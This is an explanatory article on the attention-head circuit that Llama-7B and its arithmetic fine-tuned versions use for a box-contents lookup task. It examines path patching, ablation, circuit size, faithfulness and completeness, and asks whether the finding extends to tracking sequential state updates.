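# The entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions: how compact it is, and whether the finding extends to sequential updates

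## Entity tracking, attention heads and what it means to localize a computation

Entity tracking is the ability to keep track of which properties, contents or places belong to which entity in a text. Readers rely on it to follow a story or a recipe, and a language model needs it to answer questions about whatever its prompt describes. Researchers often study it with boxes. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave language models prompts of this kind, though with seven boxes:

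> The apple is in Box F, the watch is in Box Q, the letter is in Box X. Box F contains the

The right continuation is "apple". Now suppose that somebody moves the apple before the question comes:

> The apple is in Box F, the watch is in Box Q, the letter is in Box X. Move the apple from Box F to Box Q. Box Q contains the

The answer now has to include both the watch and the apple. A model that copied the item listed beside "Box Q" in the opening list would miss the apple, and for Box F it would return the apple, which is no longer there.

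The prompt without a move requires a *binding lookup*, which means retrieving what the text paired with an entity when the text stated the pairing once and never changed it. *Sequential updates* are a series of operations, each of which changes the state left by the previous ones. One move is the smallest case. Two moves show how one step can depend on another. After "Move the apple from Box F to Box Q. Move everything in Box Q to Box X", Box X holds the letter, the watch and the apple, but the second sentence, which moves the watch and the apple there, doesn't name either of them.

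Much of the literature reserves "entity tracking" for tasks that involve state changes. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) built the box task that Prakash and colleagues adapted. Their version gives models an initial description and a series of state-changing operations, then asks for an entity's final state. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) likewise describes human readers as both maintaining and updating their picture of a scene. When no operation affects the box in question, a model can answer correctly by copying from the initial description, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) treats these trivial cases separately. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, treat binding as a prerequisite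 for entity tracking. The terminology matters mainly because calling a lookup "entity tracking" makes it easy to mistake evidence about lookups for evidence about updates.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a numbered position. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers added. The model converts the final vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

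Two kinds of component write to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one, and the heads in a layer work in parallel. Llama-7B, the model that Prakash and colleagues analyzed, has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

A head does its copying in a few steps. It computes a *query* vector from the current position and a *key* vector from each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight that position receives. The head also computes a *value* vector for each position, adds the values up according to the weights, and writes the result into the stream. With $x_j$ for the stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

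$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j,$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that the model learned in training. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves of this are separable. Queries and keys settle where a head copies from; $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what it copies.

In the box prompt, the model makes its prediction at the final "the", many positions after "apple". MLP layers can't move information between positions, so one or more attention heads must bring the information about "apple" forward. Those heads need a query that matches the apple's position and not the watch's, and an earlier computation must supply it. Localizing the lookup means finding which heads move the information and which supply the query.

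Researchers doing this kind of work tend to study MLP layers less than attention heads. Elhage and colleagues reported much less success in understanding MLP layers than heads, and Prakash and colleagues searched only among heads, counting every MLP layer as part of the computation.

### Activation patching and ablation

The main tool for finding such heads is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation (the vector it produces) in one run of a model with its activation from another run to see what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves one component's output, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites that component's output with the saved one. If the model's preference shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component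 carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The two prompts share their language and sentence structure, so those cannot explain the shift. Such an experiment takes three runs, one for each prompt and a third with the patch (*PatchLens*, 2026). In practice, researchers repeat the patched run for every layer and position they care about.

Ablation is a blunter method that replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, to see what the model then gets wrong. If the component contributes several things, ablation removes them all at once.

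*PatchLens* treats an unchanged output after patching as a sign that the relevant information lay elsewhere in the model, which seems hasty. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit in which a later component needs correct input from both A and B. Copying only A from a working run into a failing one then improves nothing, although the model uses A. They also describe the opposite arrangement, in which A or B alone is enough. Corrupting A in a working run then does no damage, because B still supplies the correct input. Copying from a working run into a failing one tests what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, copying the other way tests what is necessary to maintain it, and neither result implies the other.

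Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that process the person but misses any that represent that the answer should be a country, since this is true of both prompts. Similarly, if two prompts about boxes differ in their objects and labels but nothing moves in either, patching between them cannot find whatever a model uses to process a move.

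### Circuits and the diffuseness view

Researchers use the term circuit for a set of components that patching has identified and that seem to belong together. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, which treats the model as a graph $G = (N, E)$ whose nodes $N$ are components and whose edges $E$ are direct causal pathways between them. A circuit is a sparse subgraph, with $N_C \subseteq N$ and $E_C \subseteq E$, that carries out a given task. Researchers choose what counts as a node. It can be a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron, and in the Llama-7B work it is one attention head at one token position. The subgraph has to be sparse because otherwise the whole model would count as a circuit for every task it can do.

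There are reasonable grounds to doubt that a sparse circuit for entity tracking exists. The computation may use so many overlapping components that no small set accounts for it. Because a scene has many parts, a network could track it with a large collection of partial rules, each right some of the time (models trained on board games are the usual example). Training rewards correct predictions and doesn't directly favour localizing a computation. Components also have to share the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the layers up to the middle of a 50-layer transformer contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so many signals must overlap.

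Recent measurements give the view some support. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models, then compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. Ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more with one discovery method, and by 5.4 points more with another. The two methods also produced different circuits for the same task, which shared, on average, 23% of the components that either one contained.

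It is unclear how far this finding applies to the box task. None of the six tasks involves a changing state, and the circuits shared mostly MLP layers, which Prakash and colleagues kept in full. The box task could therefore still rely on a small set of attention heads. At most, the finding makes it likely that the MLP layers also contribute to much else besides box lookups.

### Two questions about compactness

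Calling a computation "compact" rather than diffuse conflates two questions: whether a few components suffice for the task, and whether anything outside them can take over.

In an invented example, a model with ten components answers 90 out of 100 box questions correctly, and someone claims that components 1, 2 and 3 perform the computation. One can ablate the other seven and measure the model's accuracy with only those three, or ablate the three and measure its accuracy with the other seven. The scores below are also invented.

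| How the model works | Correct answers with only 1–3 running | Correct answers with 1–3 ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 do the job, and nothing else can | 90 | 10 |
| 1–3 do the job, and 4–6 can do it in their absence | 90 | 85 |
| All ten contribute a little | 25 | 65 |

Running the three components alone gives a perfect result in both of the top two rows, so that test can't distinguish them. But in the middle row, switching off the "circuit" barely changes what the model does. A computation is compact to the extent that few components suffice for it and little outside them can replace them, and diffuse to the extent that either condition fails.

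The case in the middle row occurs in real models. In GPT-2-small, an early and much-studied language model, certain heads complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" by copying the name "Mary". When researchers ablate one of these heads, a backup head that had been contributing little contributes more and partly makes up for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups restore about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablation understates the original head's importance but doesn't hide it completely.

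Because of backups, researchers also test a circuit's *completeness* by removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the effects. If the full model's performance drops less, something outside the circuit is compensating. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searched for the missing components in GPT-2-small, and adding eight components to the known circuit cut its measured incompleteness by about half, from 0.47 to 0.24.

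Other circuits seem to have no such backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched four models for circuits that handle the distinction between animate and inanimate things. After removing the circuit from each model, it repeated the search on the rest and found almost nothing that could do the task. The paper acknowledges that the search could have missed a backup scattered over a much larger set of connections, which is the kind the diffuseness view would predict.

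### Reading a state out of a model

Other researchers study whether a model represents the state of a described world at all. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations to predict some fact, such as whether the apple is in Box Q. Tang and colleagues, for instance, train a separate probe for each of the 100 objects that can appear in their boxes. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes an early success of this approach in 2021, when researchers gave a language model descriptions of actions in a small, constrained world and found evidence that its activations represented the resulting state.

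A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can extract. It does not show whether any later component uses the information, or which components put it there, since the probe receives only the sum of their outputs in the residual stream. Conversely, a handful of heads could retrieve the apple when needed even if the model never stored a readable inventory of all the boxes. A decodable state is therefore compatible with both a compact and a diffuse computation, and interventions are needed to distinguish them.

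If a computation can be localized, people who want to inspect or correct a model have fewer places to look when it gets something wrong. Elhage and colleagues hoped that this sort of reverse engineering might even help people anticipate safety problems in future models. Li and Subramani point out that some methods for editing models or making them safer assume that circuits are separable. If the computation is diffuse, a local change may miss part of it or damage something unrelated.

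Prakash and colleagues report that 72 nodes reproduce Llama-7B's accuracy on the box task, and that the same heads account for most of the performance in fine-tuned versions of the model (versions trained further on new data), including two trained on arithmetic. In all of their prompts, the contents of the boxes stay where the opening list put them. If the result holds up, it is evidence that a binding lookup can be compact. It is not yet known whether something similar holds when the contents move and later moves depend on the results of earlier ones.

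## Finding the heads in Llama-7B: the box task and path patching

The dataset that Kim and Schuster built describes seven boxes, each holding up to three objects, and then a series of twelve operations. Prakash and colleagues kept the seven boxes, put exactly one object in each and left out the operations. They also left out the instruction and the two worked examples that Kim and Schuster put before each question, so a prompt is just the list and an unfinished sentence. Here is an invented one in the same format:

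> The apple is in Box F, the watch is in Box Q, the book is in Box X, the cup is in Box B, the hat is in Box M, the map is in Box T, the bell is in Box H. Box B contains the

The next token should be "cup". Llama-7B has an accuracy of 0.66 on 500 prompts like this, well above the 0.14 (one in seven) expected from picking one of the listed objects at random.

### Why the prompts have this form

Leaving out the operations reduces the task to a binding lookup, which is much easier to analyze. But success at lookups may be weak evidence of success at updates. Kim and Schuster had shown this when they reanalyzed a 2021 study by Li, Nye and Andreas, who trained probes to read the contents of beakers from a model's activations. The probe was right in 86.8% of the trivial cases, where a beaker kept its initial contents or ended up empty, and in 3.1% of the others.

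Prakash and colleagues also changed the word order. Kim and Schuster's lists have the form "Box B contains the cup", which the question repeats almost word for word. Language models are good at continuing a phrase that has already occurred. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", where the earlier "Nathan" makes GPT-2 assign a much higher probability to "athan" coming next. A model could answer the box question in the same way with the original word order. In the new order, continuing the repeated phrase gives the wrong answer, because "Box B" in the list is followed by a comma and then the hat.

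The reordering also puts "cup" before "Box B". Attention heads can copy only from the current position and earlier ones, so the vector at "cup" can't contain the label of the cup's own box at any layer. A head therefore can't find the cup by matching the label in the question against a label stored at "cup". It could have done so with the original word order, so the circuit may partly reflect how Prakash and colleagues phrased the list.

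The box labels are random letters. If the boxes were numbered in order, the label "4" would also give the box's place in the list, and a model could find the fourth object without matching labels. Each object is a single token, which Prakash and colleagues describe as a convenience. This lets one probability measure the whole answer. It also helps prompts line up token by token, so that a head at a given position can be compared across prompts.

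### Path patching

Overwriting a head's output can change everything the model computes afterwards, so ordinary activation patching doesn't show whether the head affects the answer directly or through other heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to separate these two effects. They used it to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences about John and Mary with the right name.

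The method takes a sender, which is one attention head, and a receiver. The receiver is either an input to some later heads (their queries, keys or values) or the final vector from which the model computes its prediction. It also takes two prompts. Prakash and colleagues pair each original prompt with a noise prompt that has a random query, random box labels and random objects, for instance one that starts "The wire is in Box K, the bus is in Box D" and ends by asking about Box R. The procedure is then as follows:

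1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with every head fixed at its saved original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the noise prompt. Let the MLP layers recompute. Record what the receiver's input would now be.
3. Run the original prompt a last time, with the recorded value in place of the receiver's normal input. Let everything after the receiver recompute, and note the probability of the correct answer.

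The other heads stay fixed in the second step, so the sender's changed output can reach the receiver only along the residual stream or through MLP layers. Any drop in the final probability therefore measures the effect of that connection alone.

Prakash and colleagues turn the drop into a score,

$$\frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{org}}}{p_{\text{org}}},$$

where $p_{\text{org}}$ is the probability of the correct token in the original run and $p_{\text{patch}}$ is its probability after patching. Suppose the model normally gives "cup" a probability of 0.60. If patching the path from some head lowers this to 0.45, the score is $(0.45 - 0.60)/0.60 = -0.25$. If another head's path lowers it only to 0.594, the score is $-0.01$, and that head hardly matters. A fall from 0.08 to 0.06 also gives $-0.25$, because the score measures relative change. Prakash and colleagues ran the search on 300 examples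 and added the paths with the most negative scores at each step.

The Llama-7B search leaves out heads that work against the correct answer. If patching a path raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.60 to 0.66, the score is $+0.10$, and the search excludes that head even though it affects the prediction. Wang and colleagues found two strong heads of this kind in GPT-2 small and included them in their circuit.

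The noise prompt also limits what the search can find. It changes the object, the label and usually the queried item's place in the list all at once, so a head may get a strongly negative score for carrying any of them, and the score doesn't show which. Like all patching, the search also can't detect anything the two prompts share. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore treat the dataset and the choice of replacement input as part of any claim about where a behaviour is located. With a different kind of noise, the same procedure could have picked out different heads.

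### Working back from the output

The search starts at the output and works backwards, following Wang and colleagues. Llama-7B has 1,024 heads at every token position, and Prakash and colleagues count 55,296 possible nodes, which implies 54 positions. Starting from the output helps because only heads at the last position can affect the next-token prediction without going through another head.

The first round therefore identifies the heads at the last token whose direct paths to the output have the lowest scores. These heads, called group A, attend mainly to the correct object, which is "cup" in the example.

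Group A needs the right queries to attend to "cup" and not to "hat". The next round of path patching finds group B, whose output affects those queries. Group B's heads are also active at the last token, and they attend to the label in the question, the "B" of "Box B contains the". Group C's heads are active at that label. They attend to the label's earlier mention, in "the cup is in Box B", and supply information that group B copies. Group D's heads are active at the earlier mention, attend to the tokens of that clause, and supply information that group C copies.

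| Group | Active at | Attends mainly to | Feeds into | Initial number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | last token | the correct object | the output | 50 |
| B | last token | the label in the question | group A's queries | 10 |
| C | the label in the question | the label's earlier mention | group B's values | 25 |
| D | the label's earlier mention | its own clause | group C's values | 5 |

The groups are linked in two ways. In *V-composition*, an earlier head writes to a position that a later head attends to, which changes what the later head copies. In *Q-composition*, the earlier head writes to the position where the later head forms its query, which changes where the later head copies from. In the formula for a head's output, V-composition changes $x_j$, the vector at the source, and Q-composition changes the weights $A_{ij}$. The links from D to C and from C to B are V-composition, and the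 link from B to A is Q-composition.

A third possibility is K-composition, in which an earlier head changes the keys at the source positions. Prakash and colleagues mark no link of this type. Their circuit includes heads that shape group A's queries, but they don't identify what gives "cup" a key that matches those queries.

### One prompt from D to A

The groups act in the reverse of the order in which the search found them. At the label in "the cup is in Box B", group D's heads collect information from that clause and write it into the residual stream. At the label in "Box B contains the", group C's heads attend to the earlier "B" and copy the information stored there. At the final "the", group B's heads attend to the label two tokens back and copy the information forward, where it becomes part of group A's queries. Group A's heads, in later layers at the same token, then attend to "cup"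 and copy it to the output.

Prakash and colleagues found that the model fetches the object from the object's own token, using groups B, C and D to determine where to attend. A different circuit could send the object itself along this route, with group D copying "cup" onto its label and groups C and B carrying the word forward to the end. Group A would then not need to attend to "cup". Establishing exactly what the three groups pass along takes further experiments. Wang and colleagues found a similar mechanism in GPT-2 small, where some heads pass on the location of a piece of information instead of copying it, which they describe as communicating with pointers.

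Prakash and colleagues see another parallel in a study of multiple-choice questions by Lieberum and colleagues (2023), where the heads that affect the output attend to the letter of the correct option and not to its text. In both cases, the final heads attend to the token that the model has to output, which is the option's letter in the multiple-choice task and the object in the box task.

The arrows in this account connect groups of heads, but group D can feed at most 12 of the 20 heads in group C. A head can only receive information from lower layers. After pruning, group D's lowest head is in layer 8 (counting from 0), and the other eight heads in group C are in layers 1 to 8. Those eight must be copying something else from the label's earlier mention, perhaps what MLP layers or heads outside the circuit put there.

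A plausible set of connections can also explain less than expected. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of how models continue repeated phrases, using a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers. They kept the original input only on the paths that are important in that account and used other text everywhere else. By their measure, those paths explained only 28.2% of the effect of the heads involved. Adding further paths through first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%. In Llama-7B, the low scores similarly show that the chosen paths matter, but finding out whether they are enough requires a separate test.

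### Blocking attention

Prakash and colleagues checked the route with a second method, attention knockout, adapted from Geva and colleagues (2023). They stop the heads at one position from attending to another position, rather than inserting activations from another prompt. They first block this attention in all layers, then unblock one layer after another. If accuracy recovers once some layer is unblocked, that layer was bringing in something the model needed.

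Two sources mattered for the last token. Heads in the initial layers get information from the label in the question, and heads in later layers get it from the correct object. ("Initial" is relative, since the group B heads that survived pruning are in layers 11 to 19 and the model's last layer is 31.) Blocking attention to a randomly chosen earlier position, as a control, didn't reduce performance. For the label in the question, the important source was its earlier mention in the list, again through the initial layers.

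This fits the path patching result well, and it can't be an artefact of how the noise prompts were constructed, because it doesn't use them. It supports the claim that the last token needs access to the object's own position. But each block affects every head in a layer at once, so the experiment confirms the route between positions but doesn't identify the heads on it. The two reported experiments also don't cover group D's attention to its own clause.

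### What the search leaves to judgement

Prakash and colleagues left the MLP layers out of the search because they were more interested in how information moves between tokens than in how the model transforms it. A "direct" path from one head to another may pass through several MLP layers, and any computation those layers do is part of the circuit but isn't counted in its size.

This could be a large omission. Wang and colleagues made the same choice in GPT-2 small, then tried removing MLP layers. Removing any one layer other than the first did little harm, but removing all the layers after the first left the model unable to do the task. If Llama-7B is similar, counting heads measures only part of the mechanism.

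A head counts as a separate node in each group it belongs to, because the groups are active at different positions. Head 23 in layer 11, for example, belongs to groups B, C and D and counts as three nodes. The 72 nodes that remain after pruning involve 67 different heads.

The other choice is how many heads to include, since path patching ranks heads by score but gives no threshold below which a head is irrelevant. Prakash and colleagues included 50 heads in group A, 10 in B, 25 in C and 5 in D, for a total of 90. These numbers are a judgement call. Pruning can only remove heads, so the final circuit could not have had more than 90. The size of group A also affects what the search for group B measures, because that search looks for heads that influence the ones already in A.

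Redundancy makes the right sizes harder to guess, because a head that duplicates others can get a weak score even if it belongs to a group that matters a lot.

When Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, they started with larger groups of 80, 30, 50 and 40 heads (200 in total). Any difference in size between those circuits and the Llama-7B circuit therefore partly reflects the starting numbers. Prakash and colleagues released their path patching script, so anyone with the Llama-7B weights can rerun the search with other group sizes.

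## Measuring how small and how complete the circuit is

Prakash and colleagues used path patching to select 90 nodes, in groups whose sizes they set by judgement. Some of these nodes might do nothing useful, and all 90 together might not be enough to answer the questions. They therefore pruned the set to 72 nodes, measured how well those do alone, and checked whether heads outside the set can make up for missing ones. Each of these tests involves switching heads off, so the results depend on how that is done.

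### Mean ablation

Prakash and colleagues use mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many prompts. The circuit consists of heads at particular positions, so a head in group A keeps its normal output at the last token and is ablated at every other position. They don't ablate any MLP layers.

Such an average still contains information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean ablation removes only what varies between prompts. Every box prompt calls for the name of an object. If some head outside the circuit makes the model favour objects over, say, colours, its average output does this too, and the circuit only has to determine which object to name. If the outputs of heads outside the circuit had been replaced with zeros instead, the circuit would also have had to determine that the answer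 is an object, and it might have needed more heads.

The averages may also help the model keep the objects apart. The prompts share a template, so the fourth object is always at the same position. If the averages are specific to each position, as in Wang and colleagues' test of their GPT-2 small circuit, the average output at that position can mark the object there as the fourth. Miller and colleagues show how this can change a circuit, using a tiny transformer that computes the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its connections carries no useful information except position. That connection belongs to the circuit if researchers ablate with zeros, but not if they ablate with activations from another input, because both inputs have the same positions. In Llama-7B, heads outside the 72 nodes could similarly supply something that group A needs to find "cup".

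### Pruning from 90 nodes to 72

The pruning test is called minimality. For each head $v$ in the circuit $C$, Prakash and colleagues choose a set $K$ of other heads from the same group, remove $K$, and measure what removing $v$ as well does to the accuracy $F$ on 500 prompts:

$$\frac{F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))}{F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))}$$

They drop $v$ if the score is below 1%. Suppose the circuit answers 300 prompts correctly without $K$. If it answers 290 correctly with $v$ also removed, the score is 10/290, or 3.4%, and they keep $v$. If it answers 298, the score is 0.7% and they drop $v$. At this level of accuracy, a difference of three prompts out of 500 is enough to keep a head, so a different sample of prompts would probably have changed the decision for a few heads.

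The set $K$ accounts for redundancy, because a simpler test would discard both heads when two do the same job. Prakash and colleagues rank the other heads in the group by how much $v$ matters when each is removed, and take up to the top 30% as $K$. Wang and colleagues mostly used the whole group. Using the whole group wouldn't work for group A, because removing the 49 other heads would do so much damage that no single head could repair it.

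Pruning reduced group A from 50 heads to 40, group B from 10 to 7 and group C from 25 to 20. Group D kept all five.

"Minimal" therefore means that each node makes some difference when some of its neighbours are missing, so fewer than 72 nodes might be enough to do the task. A group A head could pass the test even if it is useful only when as many as 14 others are removed, and the circuit might work without it when those 14 are in place. This doesn't weaken the compactness claim, since a smaller sufficient set would make the circuit even more compact.

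### Accuracy with only the circuit running

Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. Llama-7B scores 0.66 on the box task, and it still scores 0.66 after Prakash and colleagues ablate every head outside the 72 nodes, which gives a faithfulness of 1.00. They also built ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each position, and these had an average accuracy of 0.00.

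That is worse than the 0.14 expected from guessing, so with a random set of heads the model probably no longer names any of the listed objects. The random circuits also include the MLP layers and the averaged outputs, so those parts can't do the task without the right heads.

The real circuit should beat these random ones fairly easily, though, because a random circuit of this kind would share only two or three nodes with it on average. The result therefore doesn't show how well a circuit with most of the same nodes would perform. Prakash and colleagues also report matching the random circuits to the real one by position, but don't mention matching them by layer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, uses a stricter control, with random heads from the same layers as the circuit. Those heads failed too, which makes it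 less likely that random circuits matched by layer would have worked in Llama-7B.

The circuit and the full model could also have equal accuracy while getting different prompts right. Each answers about 330 of the 500 correctly, but they could both be right on as few as 160 and disagree on the other 340. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) call a ratio of overall scores *soft* faithfulness. *Hard* faithfulness, which they regard as closer to behaviour, measures whether the circuit predicts the same token as the model on each prompt. The Llama-7B study reports only soft faithfulness.

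When Miller and colleagues examined the GPT-2 small circuit prompt by prompt, they found that it matched the model well on average but not on many individual prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. Accuracy can't produce such outliers, because each answer is either right or wrong, but a circuit and a model can have the same accuracy while failing on different prompts. Anyone using the entity-tracking circuit to explain why Llama-7B misses a third of the prompts would first have to check that the circuit misses the same ones.

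### How small 72 is

The circuit's share of the model depends on what one counts.

| What is counted | In the circuit | In the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads at all 54 token positions | 72 | 55,296 | 0.13% |
| Heads at the three positions that the circuit uses | 72 | 3,072 | 2.3% |
| Heads at the last token | 47 | 1,024 | 4.6% |
| Distinct heads, at any position | 67 | 1,024 | 6.5% |
| MLP layers | 32 | 32 | 100% |

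In slides for a conference talk, Prakash and colleagues give the size as "75/55296 (<0.1%)". Their paper gives 72 nodes instead of 75, and both counts are more than 0.1% of the total (75 nodes would be 0.14%). The discrepancy is trivial, but the percentage also depends on the length of the prompt, which is a bigger problem. If the prompts were twice as long and the circuit consisted of the same 72 nodes, the share would fall to 0.07% even though the model did the task in the same way.

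The count of nodes is more useful for experiments that overwrite activations during a run, since these can change a head at one position and leave it alone elsewhere. Editing the model's weights changes each of the 67 heads at every position in every text, so the count of distinct heads, 6.5% of the model's total, is the better figure for that purpose.

Tracking positions still has advantages. Haklay and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Circuits that specified positions had orders of magnitude fewer connections than circuits that didn't, and were about as faithful. Ignoring positions can also hide important components. If a connection helps at one position and hurts at another, the two effects partly cancel when researchers add them up. In the task about John and Mary, Haklay and colleagues found that allowing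 this cancellation replaced 17.1% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, whereas changing only the sample of prompts replaced 3.9%.

*Failure by Interference* (2025) measures circuit size in the same way as the Llama-7B study, counting heads at specific positions and keeping all MLP layers, so the circuits' sizes can be compared fairly. Its task is to close parentheses correctly. For Llama2-7b, 9 heads were enough to reach a faithfulness above 0.9 with one parenthesis, 24 with two and 50 with three. GPT-2 XL needed 10 heads with one parenthesis and 8,179 with two. This counting method therefore doesn't guarantee a small circuit, and the 72 heads in the Llama-7B circuit are unremarkable for a model of this size.

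Comparisons between counts made with different methods are much less reliable. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measured how many components it takes to account for 90% of a prediction in models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A method that took the signs of the contributions into account gave a few dozen to a few hundred components, while the more common method gave counts two to three orders of magnitude higher for the same models. A count such as 72 components is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

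### What happens when part of the circuit is missing

For the completeness test, Prakash and colleagues remove a set $K$ of the circuit's nodes from both the circuit and the full model $M$. The incompleteness score is the difference between the two accuracies,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|,$$

and it should be close to zero if the circuit includes everything relevant. There are far too many possible subsets to try, so they tested each of the four groups and ten random subsets of the circuit.

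| Nodes removed | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Group A (40) | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Group B (7) | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Group C (20) | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Group D (5) | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Random subset (average of ten) | 0.11 | 0.00 |

For every group except C, the full model does noticeably better than the circuit when the group is removed from both, so something outside the circuit's 72 nodes contributes. Prakash and colleagues suggest that there may be additional heads that always take part in the task, or backup heads. The test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities or identify the heads.

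The search could easily have missed backups. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) explains the difficulty with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw seems to make no difference. The remedy is to hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits, and then ask what Suzy's throw does. The same remedy works in GPT-2 small. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the importance of components without holding anything fixed, the backup heads scored 0.74 and the heads they back up scored 0.14. When they held downstream components fixed, the order reversed, with the backup heads at 0.60 and the heads they back up at 1.16.

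Path patching includes a version of this remedy, since it freezes the other heads while measuring a head's direct effect on the output. In the search for group A, a backup therefore can't hide the importance of the head it backs up. But a backup that is dormant in the intact model has almost no effect of its own, so the search misses it. Measuring faithfulness wouldn't reveal the omission either. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats this kind of redundancy as an OR gate, where either of two inputs is enough. It compared circuits found only by corrupting a working run with circuits found by also repairing a corrupted run, which should catch more of the redundant parts. For two of the three discovery methods it tried, the two kinds of circuit had similar faithfulness.

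The gaps in the table, however, are weaker evidence of an incomplete circuit than they look. A model that has lost track of which object is in which box would still score 0.14 by guessing among the seven objects. The full model scores 0.19 without group A and 0.23 without group B, so much of its remaining accuracy could come from guessing. The circuit drops to roughly zero, apparently because it can no longer even name one of the listed objects. If so, the heads outside the circuit mostly help the model do this, and only a small part of the gap reflects another way of finding the right box.

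Group C, which consists of 20 nodes at a single token, is the clearest case. Removing it lowers the full model's accuracy to 0.04, well below chance. The rest of the model doesn't seem able to replace what those heads bring to the label in the question.

Group D differs in that the full model loses only 0.08 without it, while the circuit loses 0.20. Other heads can evidently do much of what group D does, or information about the list reaches group C in other ways. This fits the fact that eight of group C's heads are in layers too low to receive anything from group D.

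Prakash and colleagues don't report what happens when all 72 nodes are removed, which is how some later work defines completeness. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) considers a circuit complete if ablating it does as much damage as ablating the whole model, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 means no damage. If ablating every head in Llama-7B brings accuracy to about zero, as the random circuits suggest, removing group C alone already gives 0.06 on that scale. Removing all four groups would probably give a similar score, but this isn't certain because heads can interact in unexpected ways.

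If removing a circuit hurts performance on its task, that doesn't show the circuit is specific to the task, since some heads may be useful for nearly everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore measure the damage to the circuit's own task and subtract the average damage to other tasks. The box task is one of the five they use. The Llama-7B study has no control of this kind. This omission is more serious than it would have seemed in 2024, because Li and Subramani have found that removing another task's circuit can hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own.

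### How a perfect score can hide cancellation

Prakash and colleagues also searched Goat-7B, the version fine-tuned on arithmetic, and found a different set of 175 nodes. When they ran only those nodes in Llama-7B, it scored 0.77, which is 11 points higher than the intact model and gives a faithfulness of 1.17. A similar set from FLoat-7B scored 0.69.

So ablating about 55,000 nodes improved the model. Prakash and colleagues suspect that Llama-7B, like GPT-2 small, has heads that work against the correct answer. A more mundane possibility is that many of the ablated heads merely add irrelevant variation, and replacing it with an average makes the signal easier to use. Either way, the intact model's accuracy reflects the combined effect of helpful and interfering components.

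A circuit can therefore have a faithfulness of 1.00 and still lack important parts. For example, a model might answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly using only its helpful heads, but 66 when its harmful heads are also active. A circuit with only some of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones could also answer 66 correctly, so its faithfulness would be perfect despite the missing heads of both kinds.

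Something like this may well have happened in Llama-7B. Prakash and colleagues left harmful heads out of the search and considered only positive contributions when pruning. If the model does contain harmful heads, a set with all the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones should outperform the full model. The 72 nodes only match it, which suggests that some helpful heads are missing.

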